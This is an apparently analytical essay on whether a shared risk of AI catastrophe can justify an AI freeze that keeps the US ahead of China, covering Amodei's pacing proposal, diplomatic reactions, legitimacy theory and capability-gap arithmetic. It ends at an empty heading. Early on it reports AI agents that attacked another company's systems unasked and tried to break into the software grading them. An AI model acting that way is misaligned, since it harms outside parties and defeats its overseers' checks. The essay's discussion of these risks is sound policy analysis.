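# Whether a shared risk of catastrophe can justify an AI freeze that preserves the leader's advantage

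## The 2026 dispute over slowing AI, and what legitimacy means in it

An AI freeze is a limit on how far or how fast artificial intelligence may be developed. It can be an outright pause, a cap on the computing power a developer may use, or a speed limit. States may agree on a freeze among themselves, or some states may impose it on others. People who propose a freeze usually argue that the most capable systems could cause a catastrophe, for instance if humans lost control of them, and that developers need time to learn how to prevent it. They consider the danger shared because such a catastrophe would harm every country, including those that had not built the system.

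In a lead-preserving freeze, every state stops where it is, so the state with the most capable AI at the start stays ahead for as long as the freeze lasts. In late 2026 the United States leads, China is its closest rival, and most other countries build no frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day). China and these other countries are all trailing states. Besides the shared danger, they have to fear that another country will use its stronger AI against them, and a freeze that protects them from catastrophe may prolong their exposure to that threat.

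In September 2026 the head of a leading AI company called for a slowdown and defended the American lead in the same essay. Officials in Washington and Beijing both objected, for opposite reasons.

### Amodei's proposal and the replies to it

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that since roughly the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was a documented incident at OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. A swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without being asked to, and had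 tried to break into the software that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei's own forecast was that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He asked for pacing, which meant slowing capability gains without stopping development. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of later ones. He considered current models worth studying, and thought an extra year or two of study before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

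The plan has three steps, which Amodei did not insist on taking strictly in order. First, every frontier company would host a team of outside evaluators with nearly the same access as an employee. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei cited a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, and he committed Anthropic to this step at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such coordination difficult. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, taking into account the problem of checking compliance.

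Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time without sacrificing the US lead. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, he saw a "grave danger" to Americans and everyone else if China moved ahead in AI, and wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports his argument that a key part of pacing is keeping the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible", because a lead gives them room to slow down. He also asked for penalties on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and for a global standards body, though he conceded that giving it real power would be hard. He raised the idea of a worldwide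 pause but thought governments were unlikely to agree on one.

A Chinese official would find the plan's sequence unequal. American companies would slow down first, at a rate that they and their allies chose. China would join later, if at all, and would have fewer chips in the meantime. The gap could hold or even widen while the front runner slowed down. But Amodei wrote that pacing on a global scale would require China's cooperation, and he told CBS News the next day that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down.

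Beijing answered within two days. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together. The state-run newspaper Global Times went much further in an editorial, quoted by Reuters in The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said that its true aim was to curb China's AI through technological barriers, preserve an American monopoly and keep China out of global governance. It also argued that shutting China out of innovation would raise the risk that humanity loses control of AI. The newspaper thus used the danger to argue for including China, whereas Amodei had used it to argue for a slowdown under American leadership.

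Another Chinese official, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin, warned of a different danger in an essay published on 13 September. According to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, he wrote that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacking, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He also described AI in hostile hands as a threat to the country's political and ideological security. Chen's fear of a rival's lead closely resembles what Amodei wrote about a Chinese lead. A freeze that preserved the current ranking would relieve Amodei's fear but not Chen's.

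In comments to the Associated Press, Lizzi Lee, a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, asked what China's cooperation on frontier safety would consist of in practice if Washington seeks it while restricting China's access to computing power. The dispute over distillation made that question harder to answer. Days before the essay, US security agencies had accused Chinese developers of aggressively extracting capabilities from American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

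Amodei's competitors Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX endorsed the essay, but the US government did not. President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted it to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins". He spoke of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI".

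The leading state's own government did not adopt the safety rationale for slowing down, which complicates the charge in the Global Times editorial. The call to slow AI came from a company, and President Trump regarded it as a gift to China. The editorial described a slowdown in which the United States set the pace and China lost its supply of chips, while Trump described one in which American companies slowed down and Chinese companies did not. Either arrangement could be called pacing, and neither side would have reason to accept the one it described.

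### What the two governments agreed, September to December 2026

Talks on AI went ahead despite the quarrel. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that the U.S. and Chinese governments had just held a dialogue on the subject while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. President Xi Jinping, in Washington that week for a summit, said at the White House that the two leading AI nations had both the capability and the responsibility to keep the technology under human control. According to Xinhua, he urged them to use their respective strengths rather than guard against each other. The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026) compared these remarks with Trump's speech at the UN and noted how far apart the two men were.

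The summit produced two commitments on AI, which the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes from the White House fact sheet. The United States and China set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump's preferred name for AI is "super intelligence") to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to establish a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that the agreement left open which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

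As the summit ended, Trump ruled out a slowdown. He told reporters on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and accused China of wanting to stop American progress. He also said he would rather not open up the technology, because a country that is ahead has no reason to.

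The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who manages relations with China for the administration, gave the fullest official account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said its purpose was to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the countries, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent publicly accepted that the two countries face some of the same dangers, but he argued only for sharing test methods and warnings while they continued to compete as before.

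Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a Pacific economic summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, over the objections of two Chinese ministries. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said in an interview that the presidents had agreed that a human should take part in any major military operation and that AI should not launch one autonomously. He stressed that this had nothing to do with the competition, and he called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to Reuters' report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that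 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The evidence for the military understanding is mostly Bessent's own account. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from volny.centrum.cz, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentioned human control in general but no specific limits on military systems. It also cites a narrower precedent from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. By late November, neither government had explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

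On 20 November Trump also changed his tone. He told reporters that the technology "may be too super", so he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by NPR, found no detail on what the guardrails would be, when negotiators would draft them or how they would apply. At home the administration was working on an accord with six AI companies, and on 3 December the two sides set dates for some of its provisions. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them: an internal team and an outside auditor for model safety by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These provisions resemble the first step of Amodei's plan more than the second, because they cover how a company monitors its models but not how fast it may improve them.

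At the start of December, the two countries had a dialogue, an agreement to set up an incident channel, a reported understanding about military decisions and a promise of guardrails. They had not agreed to limit how capable a system either could build, how quickly, or with how much computing power. Neither was offering the other a freeze of any kind. If an American government does propose one, trailing states will remember that its president said repeatedly during these months that he meant to stay ahead. They could conclude that new evidence had alarmed him, or that the freeze was another way to keep the lead.

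### What legitimacy means

Whether China, or a country such as Kenya that has no frontier AI, should accept such a freeze is a question of legitimacy. A rule is legitimate when the parties it binds have good reason to accept it other than payment or fear of punishment. A state that trains no large models because nobody will sell it the chips is complying with a limit it has never accepted, and it is likely to drop that limit once it makes its own chips. Trump conceded on 20 November that China would manufacture whatever the United States declined to sell.

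Scholars use "legitimacy" in two senses. A rule is legitimate in the normative sense if there is good reason to accept it, whatever anyone thinks of it. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if the parties regard it as rightful, which a researcher can establish from their statements and conduct. The history of the slave trade shows that a rule can be legitimate in either sense without the other. In the eighteenth century, Europe's maritime powers accepted that their merchants could buy people in Africa and sell them in the Americas, and even wrote the trade into treaties. The rule was legitimate in the sociological sense among those states but not in the normative sense, since the people it harmed most had every reason to reject it. After Britain abolished its own slave trade in 1807, it pressed other states to let each other's warships stop and search suspected slave ships. There was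 good reason to accept that rule, but important states refused it for decades. The United States, whose sailors the Royal Navy had forced into service, held out until 1862, partly because it distrusted what the world's strongest navy would do with a right to stop ships.

China's replies in September are evidence about legitimacy in the sociological sense, since they indicate that Beijing would not accept a slowdown on Amodei's terms. They do not settle the normative question of whether Beijing would be right to refuse. It is also unclear whose reasons count. When Chen Yixin worried about political and ideological security, he was speaking for a government that wants to stay in power, and Chinese citizens may have reasons their government lacks to accept a safety rule. They could also have reasons to reject a rule their government accepts, for example if the government gave up their chance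 of catching up in exchange for favours to itself.

Legality is a separate question. States create international law largely by consenting to it, and they can consent because they are weak. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty obtained through the unlawful threat or use of force, but it has no such rule for economic pressure. A trailing state that signed a freeze to regain its chip supply would probably have made a valid treaty, but might still have no good reason to regard the terms as rightful. A voluntary moratorium, by contrast, may deserve acceptance without having legal force.

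A rule can be legitimate without being fair, because it can divide burdens and benefits badly while those who lose out still have reason to accept it. The member states of the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets safety standards for air travel, reserve a group of seats on its council for the countries of chief importance in air transport. A small country may think that unfair, but it still has good reason to follow the standards because they prevent collisions. The case for a lead-preserving freeze has to take the same form. Its defenders can admit that the freeze favours the leader and argue that the trailing states still have sufficient reason to accept it.

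Credibility, finally, is the degree to which a trailing state is justified in believing the leader's stated reason for a freeze. This is separate from whether states should accept the freeze itself. A cynical leader might propose a freeze that everyone ought to accept because the danger happened to be real, while a sincere leader might propose one that nobody else should accept. Credibility affects whether a trailing state should accept a freeze when that state cannot examine the danger for itself and has to rely on the leader's account. If it has no grounds to believe the account, it may have no reason that it can act on, even when the danger exists.

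The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane offer a standard for judging such cases in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). Writing about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, they defined legitimacy as a right to rule, which includes making rules and rewarding compliance or penalizing noncompliance. They rejected state consent alone as too weak a test, partly because powerful states can make refusal ruinous for weak ones. They also rejected democracy on the model of a national government as too demanding for an international body. They proposed three requirements that fall between these two tests.

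The first is minimal moral acceptability, which requires that the institution not persist in serious injustice. By serious injustice they mainly meant violating the most basic human rights. A cap on training the largest AI models would probably meet this standard, but it would struggle to if its enforcers cut poor countries off from computing that hospitals or the food supply depended on.

The second requirement, comparative benefit, is that the institution provides something its members could not get without it, and that no feasible alternative would serve them clearly better. A freeze that prevented a catastrophe would provide such a benefit. An institution fails the third requirement, institutional integrity, when what it does differs widely from the goals and procedures it professes. An AI safety body that inspected Chinese data centres but approved American ones without inspection would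 fail this requirement, even if its founding treaty were sound.

Buchanan and Keohane treated the three requirements as considerations that add up, so an institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more fully it meets them. They also required it to release enough information for outsiders to judge its performance and contest its aims, and they gave special weight to the continuing consent of democratic states. Under that last provision, China's refusal would count for less than India's, and a Chinese critic could fairly object that the standard favours the side with more democracies. The three requirements do not depend on this provision, and any government can apply them to a proposed freeze.

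Comparative benefit is the hardest of them for a lead-preserving freeze to meet. Suppose a common ceiling, a single limit for all countries that the trailing ones could still rise to, would prevent the same catastrophe. It would serve most states better than a freeze that also fixed the ranking, so the freeze would need some further justification. The leader may reply that a common ceiling is not feasible. That could be true for technical reasons, for instance if inspectors could not tell when a country reached the ceiling. It could also be true only because the leader refuses to sign, and a leader can hardly cite its own refusal as a reason for everyone else to accept staying behind.

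## Which kinds of freeze preserve a lead

Whether a freeze preserves a lead depends on its design. If states only slow down, it also depends on which ones do and by how much.

The example measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines an AI model's scores on many tests into a single number. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, scores 150 on the index. Epoch AI, the research organisation that produces the index, calculated from data from 1 September 2026 that the best score in the world had risen at a steady rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024.

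Suppose the trailing state is four months behind the leader, which at this rate is about 4.7 points. The four months are only an illustration, taken from Epoch AI's May 2026 figure for the average lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, behind closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. The figure does not measure the gap between the United States and China. It is also lenient toward open models, since Epoch counted an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one was clearly better. Without that allowance, the lag was six months and the average gap was eight points.

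The example also assumes that both states improve at the same steady rate until a freeze begins, that one index measures everything that matters, and that both states obey the freeze. Under these assumptions, the trailing state would stay 4.7 points and four months behind indefinitely if there were no freeze.

### Four designs and their effect on the gap

| Design | Gap after eight months | Time until the trailing state reaches the leader's starting level |
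|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 4.7 points | 4 months |
| Both stop where they stand | 4.7 points | never, while the freeze lasts |
| Common ceiling at the leader's level | none | 4 months |
| Both halve their rate | 4.7 points | 8 months |
| Only the leader halves its rate | none | 4 months |

If both states stop where they are, the gap in points is the same as it would have been without a freeze. But the trailing state can no longer reach the leader's starting level or overtake the leader.

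The date of a mutual halt also matters, because the gap between the best American and Chinese models changes abruptly when companies release new ones. In Epoch AI's September data, the best Chinese model on 15 July 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, scored 8.9 points below the best American one, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The next day the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the gap fell to 5.2 points. These figures are approximate, since the scores have margins of error of a few points, but a halt on 15 July would have locked in a larger Chinese deficit than a halt two days later. A government that expects a strong release from one of its own companies therefore has reason to delay signing until the model is out.

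If a common ceiling is set at the leader's present level, the leader stops at once and the trailing state reaches that level four months later. If the ceiling is seven points higher, the leader reaches it in six months and the trailing state in ten, so the leader has four months alone at that level. A ceiling below the leader's present level can preserve the lead if it applies only to new models. For example, if the limit is two points below a model the leader already has and may keep, the trailing state can gain 2.7 points before it has to stop, two points behind the leader.

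If Amodei's pacing is extended to everyone and both states halve their rate, each improves by seven points a year. The gap stays at 4.7 points, but the trailing state now needs eight months to cover it. The lag grows from four months to eight over the first eight months, as the trailing state covers at half speed the ground that the leader covered at full speed.

Whether that harms the trailing state depends on what it fears. If it fears the gap in capability, nothing has changed. But the leader now has each new capability to itself for twice as long, which matters if the trailing state fears what the leader might do in that time. Chen Yixin's worry about software vulnerabilities is an example, because an American model that could break into Chinese infrastructure would have no Chinese equal for eight months instead of four. But Chinese engineers would also have longer to prepare for each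 such model before it arrived.

If only the leader halves its rate, the gap shrinks by seven points a year and closes in eight months, after which the trailing state moves ahead. This is the slowdown that Trump described. The leader can prevent it by slowing the trailing state as well, for example by denying it chips. If a chip shortage halves the trailing state's rate, the gap stays the same, as it would if both had agreed to slow down, even though the trailing state did not agree. If the shortage cuts that rate to a quarter, or 3.5 points a year, the lead grows by 3.5 points a year even though the leader has also slowed down.

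A trailing state may also slow down without any new restriction, because when the leader slows down, there is less to learn from it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies could not follow American ones. They follow by distilling American models, adopting methods that American companies have already shown to work, reading those companies' research and sometimes stealing their secrets. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* counts this effect on followers as a reason for the United States to slow down even without China.

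Estimates of how much of the lead would survive differ. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead, but probably not all of it, if American companies faced limits on their computing power or their use of AI in research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. Neither case has been observed, but the two views are compatible, because a rival can catch up with a leader that has stopped by copying its existing work, but must do more work of its own to pass one that is still advancing.

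The assumption that the frontier rises at a steady rate also matters. Before reasoning models arrived in September 2024, it was rising by only about six points a year, according to Epoch AI. Recursive self-improvement may speed up progress again. At 28 points a year, a four-month lag would equal 9.3 points. A trailing state that expected this might prefer a mutual halt to no freeze, because being second would harm it less under the halt than in the race.

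### How far China is behind

Epoch AI has compared American and Chinese models directly, though only up to December 2025. For each day, it took the best Chinese model and found the last date on which the best American model was no more than one point ahead. From 2023 on, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The same calculation on the September data puts Kimi K3 about four and a half months behind on the day of its release. The model's reception was consistent with that result, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in one coding test and unsettled officials who had been reassured by estimates of a six-to-12-month lag.

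However, public tests probably overstate the abilities of Chinese models. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre for AI, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model was about level with American models two months old. On the tests that CAISI had chosen in advance, some of them unpublished, it was about eight months behind. As an American government body, CAISI has an interest in the result, but *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models, by almost a factor of two.

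The gap also varies by skill. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared the model's hacking ability with that of the best American models. On 41 tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the strongest American models did so on 20 tasks on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the American models reached step 28.5. A freeze that preserved a modest gap on a general index could therefore preserve a larger one in hacking.

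Chinese media usually give the gap as a percentage. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, cites 2.7 percent from Stanford University's AI Index Report, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. These figures are consistent with a lag of several months. On Epoch's index, Kimi K3 scored about 3 percent less than Claude Fable 5 while it was four and a half months behind. A percentage depends on where the scale starts, so it doesn't show how long catching up would take.

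Even a lag in months depends on how it is defined. A trailing model rarely has exactly the same score as an older leading one, so the analyst must compare it with the next weaker leading model or the next stronger one, or fit a smooth line through each country's results. The blogger scaling01 explains these options in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers the smooth line.

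Estimates of China's lag behind the US from late 2026 are mostly a little over half a year. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, close to ChinaTalk's figure. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to nine months. The best single estimate is probably six or seven months, and Trump's claim of a year or more is higher than any of these. If the lag is six and a half months, China would need that long to reach a common ceiling set at the American level, and 13 months to catch up if the US had halved its rate of progress.

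For countries without frontier AI, such as Kenya, a lag measured in months means little. They can reach a common ceiling only if they obtain chips and expertise, or if someone who has reached it releases a model they can download. A freeze that also banned the release of open-weight models would rule out the second option.

### What a capability limit leaves untouched

Two states can have models with the same score and still differ greatly in power, and part of the difference may be hidden because companies do not release everything they build. A freeze that applied only to released models would preserve the American lead even if published scores converged, because American companies could go on improving their internal models. At 14 points a year, those models would gain seven points in six months while the public ones stood still and outsiders saw the gap close. ChinaTalk expects that longer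 delays before release would sustain the true American lead and might widen it, since Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from.

A capability limit would also preserve a lead in chips. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Although the limit would stop the side with more chips from running a better model, that side could still run more copies. A government with 16 times as many copies searching for flaws in foreign software would find more of them.

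Knowledge is harder to freeze than hardware. Many proposals limit the computing power used to train a model, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge capability. Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research, because better algorithms and data let developers get more capable models from the same computing power. Without such restrictions, the state with the best researchers keeps improving its models even when every state faces the same limit on computing power. Even a complete halt to training has gaps. AI Futures Project considers a rule that companies use all their computing power to serve customers, and warns that they could stockpile training data beforehand and that human engineers would still find ways to run models more cheaply.

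Serving customers also brings in money that companies can use to buy chips and hire researchers for when the freeze ends. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, 80,000 Hours reports. Under a mutual halt, the American companies would keep selling the best models in the world without facing new rivals. A common ceiling would favor them less, because customers would choose by price once Chinese models were equally good. Kimi K3 already cost 40 percent less than an Anthropic model that it outranked in one comparison, according to Axios. How much business Chinese companies could win would depend on whether they had enough chips to serve the customers.

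### Breakout

The chips, data and expertise that a state keeps during a freeze also allow a breakout, a quick return to forbidden development. Suppose two states obey the same limit, and training the first model beyond it would take 1.2 million chip-months (a chip-month is the work of one chip for one month). The leader has 400,000 chips and the trailing state has 100,000. If each used all its chips, the leader would finish in three months and the trailing state in a year.

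If inspectors need two months to notice a violation and governments need another month to agree on a response, the leader can finish its model in those three months, while the trailing state would have completed a quarter of the work. With the 16-to-one ratio, however, a run that took the leader three months would take the trailing state four years. The agreement therefore protects the leader against cheating by the trailing state but gives the trailing state little protection against cheating by the leader, although both accepted identical terms.

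The real advantage would probably be smaller. A state cannot move every chip to a single training run without cutting off its customers, and the trailing state might steal the finished model instead of training its own. Going further beyond the limit also gets harder, because each step up in capability takes several times as much computing as the last, according to ChinaTalk. If each step took four times as much, a fourfold advantage in chips would put the leader only one step ahead in the same time. That may still be enough to frighten a rival, and the leader could get it without cheating, because it would restart faster if the freeze expired or collapsed for any other reason.

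### Questions to put to a proposed freeze

A trailing state can judge from a draft's answers to a few questions whether it would preserve the lead:

- How far may the trailing state still rise? If it may rise to the level of the leader's best model, the draft is a common ceiling. If it has to stop where it is, the draft fixes the ranking.
- Does the limit apply to models that the leader has already built, including those it has not released? An exemption for them can turn a common ceiling into a permanent gap.
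- Can the trailing state obtain the chips it needs to reach the limit? A ceiling that it has no means of reaching is, in practice, a halt for that state alone.
- How long would each side need for a breakout, and how does that compare with the time in which others could detect it and respond? The draft could bring the two periods closer together by putting the larger stock of chips under stricter control.
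- Who decides when the freeze ends? If the leader can end it alone, it can wait until its chips, data and researchers are ready, and the trailing state will learn the date last.

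## The argument from shared danger, premise by premise

A defender of a lead-preserving freeze has to offer trailing states a reason that is also theirs. The best one available is the shared danger. In its strongest version, the argument has five premises:

1. Past some level of capability, AI carries a serious risk of global catastrophe.
2. The risk arises whoever crosses that level, the leader included.
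3. A freeze lowers the risk, and milder measures do not lower it enough.
4. The gap that remains between the states is no larger than safety requires.
5. The freeze binds the leader as well.

If these premises are true, a trailing state has a reason to accept the freeze whatever it thinks of the leader, because the freeze protects the state's own people. The disadvantages of remaining second could still outweigh that reason, so the state also needs to estimate how much danger the freeze would remove and how much the state would give up by accepting it.

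### How serious the risk is, and who could cause it

The obvious objection to the first premise is that nobody has shown such a level exists. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, examined an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked their government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research. The institute found empirical support for the claim that AI systems are taking over this research, but less evidence about the consequences. Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up in capabilities, and even full automation might only keep the present trend going. The institute considered the dangers plausible but hard to evaluate.

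The argument requires the risk to be serious, not certain. In 1979 American regulators grounded the DC-10 airliner less than two weeks after a crash in Chicago, months before investigators published their findings. But uncertainty does affect what kind of freeze the danger justifies. The Institute for Progress proposes naming the riskiest research activities in advance and slowing them only if developers pass a defined threshold. Such a conditional freeze is less demanding for a trailing state, which gives up nothing until the evidence arrives.

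It also matters whether the danger lies in a level of capability or in the speed of change. In the institute's most worrying scenarios, AI advances every week or every day by as much as Anthropic's Mythos model did in hacking. The fitting response to that danger is a speed limit, which would also prolong the period when only the leader has each new capability.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) offers an objection to the second premise. He argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on who builds the technology, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, a careful developer might safely cross a level at which a careless one would cause a catastrophe. A leader that considers itself careful could then conclude that it should go first instead of freezing.

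However, the leading companies' record does not support exempting them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an American company, and Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The harm from a mistake would also cross borders. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper on how such agreements might end, assumes that the important risks fall on all of humanity. A family in Nairobi would bear the consequences of an error in California with no say in how carefully the engineers there worked.

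### Shared danger and the danger of a rival's lead

Public proposals usually combine two fears. One is that humans will lose control of an AI system. That would harm Americans and Chinese alike, so either government can cite it to the other as a reason for restraint. The other fear is that the rival will get ahead. An American official who tells Beijing to accept second place because a Chinese lead would be dangerous explains why the United States wants the freeze, but gives China no reason to want it. Chen Yixin could make the same argument to Washington about an American lead.

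Both fears appear in one passage of Amodei's September essay, which *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises. Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would risk producing misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, while American companies were carefully preventing it. Even if the Chinese projects avoided that risk, he continued, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. The first claim concerns a shared danger, although a Chinese reader would dispute which side is being careful. In the second, Amodei assumes that Chinese developers control their systems and still finds their lead unacceptable.

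Bauschard objects that Amodei treats AI as hard to control when discussing its general risks but as an obedient tool when discussing China. The objection is weaker than it looks, because nobody yet knows whether advanced AI will be controllable, and a prudent government prepares for both cases. But the two cases call for different policies. If researchers solved the control problem, the main reason for limiting every country would disappear, while the reasons for keeping China behind would remain.

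Many American arguments for a lead would survive that test unchanged. Anthropic's policy paper *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* (May 2026) held that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, faulted the Biden administration for not acting fast enough to "maintain and extend America's lead". In the testimony *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, defended export controls as a way to preserve America's technological, economic and security advantages. These aims are understandable for an American, but they give China no reason to cooperate.

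The mixture also affects how long a slowdown would last. According to Bauschard, Amodei thinks companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. That lead would then limit the slowdown even if safety research needed longer. Amodei can reply that the shared danger would also grow if a less careful developer took the lead. That reply is consistent, but China would have to agree that its own developers were the less careful ones.

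Fear of a rival's lead can still support an agreement if both sides feel it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences partly because each feared what the other might do once protected by a working defence. Such an agreement relieves both sides' fears if it leaves them roughly level, but only the leader's if one side stays ahead. An ally such as Japan might accept the danger of a Chinese lead as its own reason to support a freeze, but China would not.

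### Whether milder measures would do

Governments could try to reduce the risk without stopping anyone. They could require companies to report incidents, test models before release, and repair the software and public-health systems that an AI-assisted attacker would exploit. The Institute for Progress recommends 23 preparatory measures, including many of these, and expects better defences to raise the level of danger at which a slowdown becomes necessary. Amodei considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable. In his November essay, he asks for risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement.

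Milder measures are weak mainly because they take time, and AI is improving quickly. The institute estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026, which left the United States about four months to prepare. It also estimated that AI's hacking abilities double roughly every five months. If a country needed a year to repair its most vulnerable software, those abilities would double more than twice before it finished. Biological defences take even longer because they depend on factories and stockpiles, whereas an attacker depends more on information.

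Milder measures might be enough to deal with misuse by people if governments started early, but they seem less adequate for a loss of control during automated research. If AI systems design their successors faster than a company can monitor them, the company will still be testing one model when the next is already in use. Only a limit on the research slows the process that causes this danger.

A freeze that capped only computing power would not slow AI progress much, because developers could still improve their data and algorithms. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei thinks a broad agreement to limit AI progress would also create an enormous incentive to defect. He wants any agreement to be either strongly verified or so narrow that breaking it would not give a violator an overwhelming military advantage. Under an unverified freeze, a state could build the dangerous system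 secretly and in a hurry. The third premise is therefore plausible for a freeze that inspectors can check and that covers research as well as chips, but doubtful for anything weaker.

### Whether safety requires the gap

The fourth premise is the weakest. A shared danger is a reason to limit what anyone builds, but not a reason to keep the second-place state behind. A Chinese model with the same capability and safeguards as an American one should be about as dangerous. Applying the same capability limit to both countries might therefore prevent the catastrophe without preserving the American lead.

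Finke's paper assumes a limit of this kind, with a single cap on training compute for the NATO countries and China. But his design still protects the signatories' lead over other countries. He recommends that a state give four months' notice before withdrawing, to leave signatories enough time to stay ahead of a non-signatory that was catching up. A country outside the agreement would have the same complaint about the signatories that China has about the United States.

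The leader can reply that every additional developer at the ceiling adds risk. Suppose each has an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 2 percent with one developer, almost 4 percent with two, and almost 10 percent with five. This is a real safety reason to keep the number small, but it does not determine which developers should be included. The states could merge several American projects to make room for a Chinese one, or run a single project jointly. A leader that accepts five developers of its own but objects to a sixth from China needs some reason besides the total number of developers.

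The leader might answer that Chinese developers are less careful. The agreement could then let a state rise to the ceiling only after inspectors had approved its safeguards, and apply the same condition to American companies. The leader might also worry that a trailing state close to the ceiling could break out of the agreement sooner. It could, but the leader is closer to the ceiling and has more chips, so the same worry justifies stricter controls on the leader.

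### A lead as time to be careful

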